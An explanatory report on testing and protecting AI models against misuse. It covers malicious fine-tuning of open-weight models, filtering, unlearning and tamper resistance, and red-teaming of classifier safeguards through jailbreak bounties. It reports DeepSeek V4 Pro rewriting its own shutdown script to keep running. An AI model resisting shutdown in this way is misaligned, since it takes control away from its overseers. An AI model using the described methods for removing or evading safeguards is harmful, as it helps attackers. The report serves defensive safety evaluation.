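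The team then ran four biology tests. It compared the results with those of a helpful-only version of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold, and those of three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | What the model has to do | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
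| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to look up | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in protocols that experts have used but never put online | Lower | Clearly higher |

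OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for this study, partly because a model may have seen the answers to older tests during training. Biologists with doctorates wrote out procedures from their own laboratory work, introduced an error into each and described the result. Even without the malicious training, gpt-oss did clearly better than competing models on this test, so that training doesn't explain its lead. Even the fine-tuned model remained below expert level at finding errors in protocols.

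SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four more tests, which covered dangerous pathogens, common methods in molecular biology, virology problems and expertise that very few biologists have. On average, the fine-tuned versions did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. That is a little less reassuring than OpenAI's own tests, where o3 beat the fine-tuned versions on three out of four. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, so DeepSeek R1 was the only open-weight rival in its comparison.

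### Why the cybersecurity training did so little

For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges at high-school, university and mixed levels. The model worked in a sealed environment with professional hacking tools and could browse the web, except for sites where the team had found solutions to the challenges. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five "cyber ranges", imitation networks in which an attacker has to chain several steps.

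Training may have slightly raised the score on professional challenges, but the change was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss stayed at or below o3's level. On the cyber ranges, all the models scored 0% unless the testers gave them hints, though four of the five ranges were supposed to be easy.

Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original model never refused these tasks. Browsing had been useful in biology, but here the fine-tuned model didn't try it 74% of the time and found something useful in only 4% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or abandoned a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in that kind of work, so a few hundred more exercises made little difference. Training on successful solutions from another OpenAI model didn't help either,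 nor did letting gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps.

The researchers also asked how far an attacker could get by simply trying again. They fitted this formula to the model's results on the professional challenges:

share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α describes how much the attempts resemble one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and the chance that all of them fail shrinks by the same factor with each one. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be only as effective as 10 independent ones, because the model would keep making the same mistakes. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching published code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live system would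 probably set off an alarm long before then.

The estimate is an extrapolation and does not account for an attacker who changes tactics between attempts. But it is more useful than the single-attempt score for deciding whether to publish weights, because someone who downloads the model can keep trying.

### How far to trust the gpt-oss results

The most important limitation is that OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. It tested the open-weight rivals largely as published, without the extra training or the same tools. For browsing, it used Perplexity's Deep Research, which appears to be built on DeepSeek R1, as a rough substitute.

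This unequal treatment makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it probably was. With equal treatment, the rivals would presumably have scored higher and gpt-oss's small lead in biology would have shrunk. The study therefore errs on the side of caution, because it probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had, an important consideration in OpenAI's decision to publish. But it also makes the rivals look safer than they were, so their scores are a poor guide to what an attacker with a seven-figure budget could have done with Kimi K2.

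OpenAI may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do. The training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. The tools were basic, although other researchers had got better results by dividing the work among several cooperating copies of a model. The team also did not try further training on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original data. Letting several copies vote on the answer to a biology question brought no improvement, but voting is only one way to use more computing. McFadyen and colleagues got their later gains mainly by letting a model work for longer on the same task. Computing also tends to get cheaper, so over time the assumed budget will buy an attacker more of it to use on the same published weights.

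Even with these gaps, this is strong evidence by the standards of open-weight releases. The attackers knew the model best and had better tools than most real attackers would, so their failure to raise the cybersecurity score means more than a beginner's would have. But readers have to trust OpenAI's account of how hard they tried, and the company was judging a model that it wanted to release.

The comparisons also depend on when they were made. In August 2025, a model that stayed below o3 was below the best closed models on sale, and Wallace and colleagues wrote that existing models were well short of "High" in cybersecurity. By July 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as similar in overall capabilities to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about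 as well on narrow cybersecurity tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

A developer can still copy OpenAI's method, but it can't rely on OpenAI's results. Performing below o3 was reassuring because OpenAI had already examined o3 and placed it under a threshold. A model well above o3 needs a new comparison and perhaps a new judgement about the threshold. Long attacks still seem difficult for open-weight models. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in a set of multi-step attacks. However, it often got through reconnaissance or the first break-in before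 it failed, so a score of zero may leave out a good deal of progress.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Another American company, Thinking Machines, used adversarial fine-tuning as one of three kinds of test for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, released in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* states that refusal can't count as a durable safeguard in a model that anyone can customise.

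The company's internal tests covered weapons and offensive cybersecurity, including whether the models could apply their knowledge in practice. They also covered a wide range of ordinary misuse, in direct requests and during tool use. Because Inkling accepts images and sound as well as text, the company also wrote a test in 17 languages that paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar. A model would do badly on these pairs if it refused every prompt or none.

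Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the developer's rules on general misuse. Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, including those about self-harm and eating disorders. FAR.AI, the research group where Dombrowski and colleagues work, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage, and whether the models could tell they were being tested. None found abilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models. Those that looked at safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models.

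Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and cybersecurity tests on these versions. They still performed comparably to existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

The range of outside testing is broader than in the gpt-oss study, but the fine-tuning appears narrower. OpenAI trained its model not to refuse requests and also tried to make it better at biology and hacking. Thinking Machines describes only the first kind of training. The company also tested the variants itself and described the results without giving scores. "Comparable to existing models" could mean slightly worse or slightly better than the best of them, and the difference matters when a decision rests on comparison with other models. Inkling was well behind the strongest models when it came out, so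 the conclusion is plausible, but an outsider can't check it from what the company published.

### One model with and without filters

Guardrail-free testing takes fewer resources than adversarial fine-tuning, and it approximates what a downloader gets on the first day, before changing the weights. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), by the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, compares the same open-weight model in both conditions. The model is the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek released on 13 August 2026. DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but the terms gave it no say over the design or findings, and the fee didn't depend on the outcome.

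According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the assessment consists of 36 evaluations: 16 of capability, 13 of behaviour and 7 of resistance to attack. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best models, open or closed, in all five areas it examined. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Its behaviour depended heavily on whether its guardrails were in place.

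The most widely reported result comes from a shutdown test described in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026). The model worked in an environment containing a script that would switch it off once it had finished a task. It rewrote the script to stay on in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. In one run, it changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

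The 40% figure isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that V4 Pro would resist a real shutdown. By Faisal's account, 80% of the runs without guardrails contained signs that the model had recognised a test, and Concordia AI itself urges caution about the result. Its public summary also doesn't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the rate with guardrails or the rate without them. Comparing the two rates is more informative, because the model was the same in both conditions. A company that judged V4 Pro by its behaviour on the guarded API and then ran the weights on its own computers would be relying on a figure that no longer applied.

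The model also depended on guardrails to resist deliberate attacks. When the testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and adapted them to the model's answers, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, adds that FAR.AI had found the model's built-in safeguards brittle in an earlier stress test.

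Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's model through an API and didn't change the weights, so its results without guardrails still reflect any refusals DeepSeek had trained into the model. An attacker who removed those refusals could get more help with harmful tasks. For open weights, testing without guardrails is a starting point, but the developer also needs adversarial fine-tuning to estimate the worst case.

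The assessment also came too late to affect whether these weights became public. Concordia AI published it in late November, more than three months after DeepSeek had released this version. It can help companies decide how to run V4 Pro, and it may influence DeepSeek's next model. Stan reports that another Chinese company, Tencent, had two outside firms test its Hy4 model before release, when a bad result could still have changed the decision.

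An open-weight model can lack safeguards even before anyone tries to remove them. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive cybersecurity and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the cybersecurity test on it. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cybersecurity and biology tasks.

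Many of these tasks have legitimate uses, and a security engineer might well prefer the model that helps. SaferAI's result also doesn't mean that GLM-5.2 would comply with a request that openly states an intent to kill. But if a model already complies with everything in a test, removing its safeguards can't raise its score. A small safety gap can therefore mean that the safeguards are hard to remove, that the model has little relevant capability, or that it had hardly any safeguards. The gap alone can't distinguish these cases, which is another reason to publish both scores, as Bowen and colleagues recommend.

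### How many developers test this way

In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found little public evidence that the leading open-weight developers tested their models under attack. Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 had a short safety section on subjects such as fraud and pornography, apparently based on tests of the model with its refusals intact.

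A more recent count suggests that the gpt-oss study didn't set a general standard. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, May 2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that developers mostly use evaluation methods designed for closed models, which miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four approaches (PE1 to PE4) for "proportional evaluation" of open-weight models, and checked them against 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

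## Can protection be trained into the weights?

If adversarial fine-tuning brings out a dangerous capability, a developer that still wants to publish the weights needs a protection built into them. The developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, try to erase the knowledge after training, or train the model so that later fine-tuning has little effect. Casper and colleagues point out that an attacker with enough data and computing power can undo any such protection, so the useful measure is how much of each the attacker needs, which is called the protection's tamper resistance.

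### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. If the developer removes documents about a dangerous subject from the pretraining data, the finished model has no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to bring back, so an attacker has to teach it the subject from the beginning.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Most of the team worked at AISI or EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Their filter first searched each document for key terms that another model had picked out of 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training set, so this step took very little computing. A small classifier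 then checked the rest and dropped those it rated as dangerous, using an estimated 0.83% as much computing as training the model did. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search had caught, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the removed subjects, they did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately. The team then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of text about those subjects, over about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid those methods but didn't affect the filtered models.

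The protection from filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and a filtered model answered them well when it was given the abstract. A search tool could supply the same information. They note that someone with a search tool could read the page without the model, which limits how much the model adds, although a model that can combine and explain many pages might still help a beginner. Circuit breaking, extra training that scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen subject, made the models fail even when they were given the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that supplied the missing information.

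The computing for ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one such run at about $50 and treats it as enough to reverse the filter. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the data to be the greater obstacle, because their collection, with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

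For some models, the data left out of training is already public. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences and which biologists use to predict the effects of mutations. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights without viral proteins, which made the models worse at predicting those proteins but hardly affected their predictions for others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. Fine-tuning that model took roughly three to six times as much computing as fine-tuning one with 650 million weights, so the cost might become a real obstacle for much larger models.

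### Why halving the data did nothing for gpt-oss

Companies have had less success than O'Brien and colleagues. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and trained a model on the rest (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). The model answered 30.8% of questions about those subjects correctly, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop. But the unfiltered model had little knowledge of these subjects to begin with, and the team didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore what filtering had removed.

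OpenAI found that filtering gpt-oss's training data did not lower its biology performance below what its general ability would predict. It had reused an earlier filter for hazardous material and also cut several biology datasets to about half their size. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini not to refuse, then compared them on biology. o4-mini is an OpenAI model that did about as well on general tests but had not had its biology data cut in this way.

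The most likely explanation is that the model could still learn from the half of the biology data that remained. If 40 documents explain a laboratory technique, for example, dropping 20 at random leaves 20 that explain it. The comparison is also weak evidence about OpenAI's filter for hazardous material, because o4-mini may have had a similar one. And the two models differed in more than their biology data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained models that differed only in whether their data was filtered. Wallace and colleagues find the result somewhat reassuring, because a model that isn't behind in biology may improve little if an attacker trains it on the missing data.

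How much a filter covers may matter too. Casper and colleagues conclude from the work so far that filtering out a whole scientific field protects more durably than filtering out a niche topic, perhaps because a model can work out a narrow missing topic from related material. They also say that companies rarely disclose how much they removed, which makes results hard to compare.

Even a broad filter can miss a few sentences of medicine in an article about cooking. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore tests removing individual tokens from the training data. It uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, in models with up to 1.8 billion weights. With the medical tokens blanked out, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents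 removed instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing.

Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, as it did for Maiwald and colleagues, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size than the filtered ones. So gpt-oss's size probably doesn't explain its result. But gpt-oss-120b is many times larger than any model in these two studies, and larger models tend to learn more from each document that a filter misses, so the trend may not continue.

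### Unlearning

Filtering requires the developer to decide what to remove before an expensive training run. Unlearning works on a finished model, by training it to do badly on a dangerous subject and to stay the same on everything else. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), adjusts the weights to make this sum small:

‖h(x) − r‖² + α‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖²

Here x is text about the dangerous subject, y is harmless text, h gives the activations of the model being trained, and h₀ gives those of the original model. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards r, a random list of numbers, so later layers can't use them. The second term keeps the activations for harmless text close to those of the original model, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

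Unlearned knowledge usually comes back after very little fine-tuning, which suggests that unlearning mostly hides it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that training after pretraining rarely reaches the model's deeper representation of a subject. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), the open-weight model Qwen3-8B answered 64.8% of the WMDP biology questions correctly before unlearning and 38.9% after a standard unlearning method. Twenty-five steps of fine-tuning brought it back to 61.0%. With the paper's own method, LOCUS, most of the knowledge was back after 100 steps, when the model scored 58.4%.

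*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a better result against an attack that used only 60 examples. After another standard method was applied, the attack raised a model's accuracy on the same subject from 26% to 63%. With the paper's added protection, accuracy after the attack was only 36%, but an attacker could probably find 600 examples.

Small budgets like these are normal in unlearning research. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses 50 documents and at most 500 steps, and acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from every model. A test of this size is reasonable for ranking methods, but it can't support a claim that a model is safe to publish. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that some well-known unlearning methods seemed to slow recovery, but only under certain training settings, and that none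 prevented it once a more persistent attacker had searched through enough settings.

Filtering was harder to undo than unlearning in Rathi and Radford's tests, but how much harder depended on the type of filtering. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens of medical text as undoing RMU, an unlearning method, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

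### Training that anticipates the attacker

A developer can also use tamper-resistant training. In one version, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker might, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. Other versions disturb the model's internal activity during safety training so that its refusals don't depend on a single fragile signal. Most of this work tries to preserve refusals and leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

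In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such defences much harder than most of their inventors had. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences, and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test, since a compliant model that has lost its abilities isn't much use to an attacker. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most effective attack.

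The defence that did best, TAR, lowered the worst score for Meta's Llama 3 8B by 0.12. But it also cut the model's score on the general test from about 45% to 18% before anyone attacked it. Few developers or users would want a model that had lost so much.

Hossain and colleagues themselves also trained seven defences into models, with similar results. They then tried a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful examples. Careful tuning of a defence called Booster reduced the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under this weaker attack, but no version of Booster or TAR that they tuned this way brought the score below 0.82 under the full attack. A developer that reported only the weaker test would be describing protection against accidents, such as a customer's training data happening to contain some harmful text. That protection has some value, but it is little evidence that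 the model would withstand a deliberate attacker.

The most promising recent result combines filtering with an attack on the model's knowledge during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed documents with medical content, again as a harmless stand-in, and then used some of them for a kind of training in reverse. Ordinary training changes the weights θ to reduce the model's prediction error L, in steps of size η. After every 50 such steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that increased the error on medical text, L_med. In simplified form, the two steps are:

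ordinary step: θ → θ − η∇L

suppression step: θ → θ + cη∇L_med

The gradient ∇ is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and c sets the strength of the suppression. In a model with about 1 billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The attacker needed only 0.10 million tokens against filtering alone, and 0.15 million against filtering followed by RMU. The advantage grew with model size.

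A twentyfold improvement is impressive, but 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining text, and an attacker could process it very quickly. The result justifies trying the method on larger models, but not relying on it yet.

### Biology, cybersecurity and the cost to users

Filtering suits subjects that depend on particular facts. Thinking Machines gives the example of biology, where much practical knowledge consists of protocols, reagents and experimental results. A model can't easily work these out for itself because they come from laboratory work, and they appear in a limited number of documents. The company still calls the idea an open research question, since a model that reasons well enough might reconstruct what the filter removed.

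Cybersecurity depends more on skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read the code, work out what it does and notice where it goes wrong, and a programmer needs the same skill to fix it. A developer could remove hacking tutorials from the training data, but removing the skill would also remove much of the model's programming ability, and few people would use what remained. An attacker can also put the most important document, the target's code, straight into the prompt. Filtering failed to protect O'Brien and colleagues' models when the prompt supplied the missing information. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence as an unsolved problem for data filtering.

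Filtering training data is also a weak way to change a model's tendencies. In earlier experiments, removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn rudeness or willingness to help with a crime from almost anywhere in its training data, because these tendencies don't require precise knowledge.

Even in biology, filtering makes a model less useful to legitimate users. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did the most damage to ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly reduced scores in biology, the field closest to medicine, but had no visible effect on other sciences. In the last phase of O'Brien and colleagues' training, the word search flagged 9.4% of the documents and the classifier cleared nearly half of those, so a developer that relies on a word search alone may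 discard a lot of harmless science. A more effective filter also leaves the model less able to help a vaccine researcher whose questions resemble an attacker's.

A developer could reduce this drawback by keeping two versions of the model. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and serve the complete version to people it trusts. Researchers who need the knowledge would depend on the developer for access.

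### Tamper resistance as a budget

A developer can honestly claim that a published model resists tampering up to a stated amount of data and computing, but not that it will stay safe whatever people do to it. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, could claim that their models stayed below a stated score on a named test after the fine-tuning attacks they tried, which used up to 305 million tokens of relevant text. They would have to add that the claim doesn't cover a model with the relevant documents in its prompt.

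The amount of training needed to undo a protection can depend heavily on what score counts as recovery. Filtering held out for hundreds of millions of tokens in *Deep Ignorance* and for about 100,000 in *DETER*. The models differed in size and subject, but the papers also used different measures. *Deep Ignorance* measured correct answers to questions, while *DETER* measured how well a model predicted medical text, which may recover long before the model can answer anything useful. A developer should choose a measure close to the harm in its threat scenario and set the recovery score before testing starts.

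The measured budget also depends on the testers' skill. It is an upper limit on the model's protection, just as a capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do, because a real attacker may know a more efficient attack. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers introducing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best resisted several hundred. A developer would do well to have outsiders run the attacks and to publish the settings they tried, provided the details don't amount to instructions for an attack.

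The data and computing requirements need separate figures because they stop different people. Almost anyone can afford about $50 of computing. Having to collect thousands of specialist documents may stop a beginner, but not a trained biologist who already has them, and it stops no one once somebody posts the collection or the fine-tuned model online. Both figures are far below the seven-figure computing budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker when it tested gpt-oss.

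## How can a developer show that the safeguards on a served model hold?

A developer that serves its model keeps the weights, so it can put safeguards around the model that no user can remove by fine-tuning, though users can still try to get around them. To show that the safeguards hold, the developer has to state whom they must stop, pay skilled people to try to defeat them, and estimate how much harm would still get through.

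### The layers around a served model

The innermost safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model and works on any subject the training covered. But the model has also learned to follow instructions, and a good jailbreak exploits this tendency.

Classifiers are separate models, usually smaller, that screen the conversation. An input classifier checks the user's message before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it midway. Classifiers don't have to be helpful, so the developer can train them only to screen. But they cover only the subjects the developer chose, and they can miss a harmful project if each message looks harmless by itself.

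Account checks limit who can send requests. A provider may ask for identification, suspend accounts that keep triggering the classifiers, and ban users who continue. These checks make repeated attempts at misuse slower and riskier, but they do little against someone who gives their real name and has a clean record. A banned user may also return under another identity.

In offline review, software and staff examine stored conversations after they end. Reviewers can spend longer on each case and connect messages sent weeks apart. The user already has the answers by the time of the review, but the provider can still close the account, contact the police or fix the weakness.

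In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), the developer keeps the other layers up to date by paying people who report jailbreaks and by retraining the model and the classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

Several layers are much stronger than one only if they fail in different cases. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If the misses are unrelated, 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If every layer misses the same attacks, 10% do. A developer therefore can't work out the combined miss rate just by multiplying the results of separate tests. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes developers testing safeguards one at a time to find where a weakness lies, and also together, which can reveal faults in how the parts interact even when each works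 properly.

### Anthropic's classifiers under attack

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it builds and tests classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list permitted explanations of high-school chemistry and forbade help with purifying restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model wrote requests and answers for each category. The team translated and rephrased these, added known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the result. To cover a new threat, the team can edit the list and generate new training data.

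The main target was the universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful requests in a subject. A beginner can't check the model's answers and would need help with most steps of a long project, so a single answer is of limited use. The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

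One report did seem to succeed, because of a software fault that testing the output classifier alone would not have revealed. The fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, a model guarded by this later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. But human attackers spent their 3,000 hours on the prototype, so the evidence that people couldn't break the system comes from a different version than the evidence that it was practical to use.

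In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested both on one system. They first replaced the separate input and output checks with a classifier that reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on the new design, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old one. A weakness counted as serious if an attack got more than five of eight questions answered at half the detail or better. The new rate is about half the old one, but with only two weaknesses found, the difference could be luck. If the designs were equally strong, chance alone would favour the new one this much about a quarter of the time.

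The new classifier was also more expensive to run, so the team split the work. A cheap check screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic in one version, to a stronger classifier. In the final system, the cheap check is a linear probe, which reuses activations the model has already computed while writing its answer:

p = σ(w·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers learned in training. The function σ turns the weighted sum into a value between 0 and 1, the estimated probability p that the exchange is harmful. During training, the team averaged the weighted sums over a run of consecutive tokens so that one odd token couldn't cause a whole conversation to be classified as harmful.

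The final system used about one fortieth as much computation as the single large classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester got all eight questions answered in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

That is good evidence, but its strength depends on who was attacking. Testers in the reward programme had also failed to find a universal jailbreak in the earlier two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer whose testers spend 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak can reasonably conclude that similar people would struggle, but better-equipped attackers may not.

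### Harmless requests that get blocked

Even a very low rate of refusals affects many people. Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, and ten of them come from people who want a weapon. A classifier that flags 0.05% of exchanges would stop 5,000 a day, at least 4,990 of them harmless. That may be tolerable when the only consequence is a refusal, but a provider that banned every flagged user would nearly always ban the wrong person. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer bans an account only after repeated suspicious requests and a warning, and a human reviews the worst cases before anyone reports the user to the authorities.

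Anthropic accepted far more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch and sent them to a less capable model. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Across all subjects, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026).

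In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. The number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 still sent it questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists therefore couldn't yet use Fable 5 for research. Such caution can also hinder people who work on public safety. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

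Some of this over-blocking is intentional. As a safety margin, Anthropic also blocks questions that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones. Narrowing the margin makes the model more useful, but it also changes the limits within which the model operates safely. The company had to check that the new classifier still caught harmful requests, because testing the old one was no longer enough.

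### From a usage policy to evidence

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a process in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and under what assumptions.
2. List the planned safeguards, including those that keep attackers from reaching the model and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have third parties collect or assess some of it.
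4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

A test of the safeguards should start from a requirement that specifies what they will prevent, rather than from a usage policy, which only lists what users may not do. For example, a developer might require that a person with $30,000, six months to spare and no laboratory training cannot get working instructions for producing a known toxin. A high refusal rate on 1,000 prompts from a public list would be weak evidence that the safeguards meet this requirement, because that person can keep trying for six months.

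Naming the attacker also lets the developer choose suitable testers. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the people the safeguards must stop and have at least the same resources. The developer should pay them well for breaking the safeguards, and they shouldn't own shares in the company, since a shareholder gains if the model passes.

Outside testers can tell more easily which safeguard stopped an attack if the developer gives them more than a public account. CyberScoop reports that between May and August 2025 OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its classifiers as well as to Claude. Both companies chose what to share, so such tests are less independent than an inspection the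 developer can't refuse.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether biology safeguards work or to compare them between companies. Current tests focus on the model and largely leave out account controls and monitoring. The report recommends a separate verdict for each major way of offering a model, because a company may sell the same model with different safeguards to different customers. That seems right, since a single verdict would hide differences in how each customer can safely use the model.

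### A safety case, step by step

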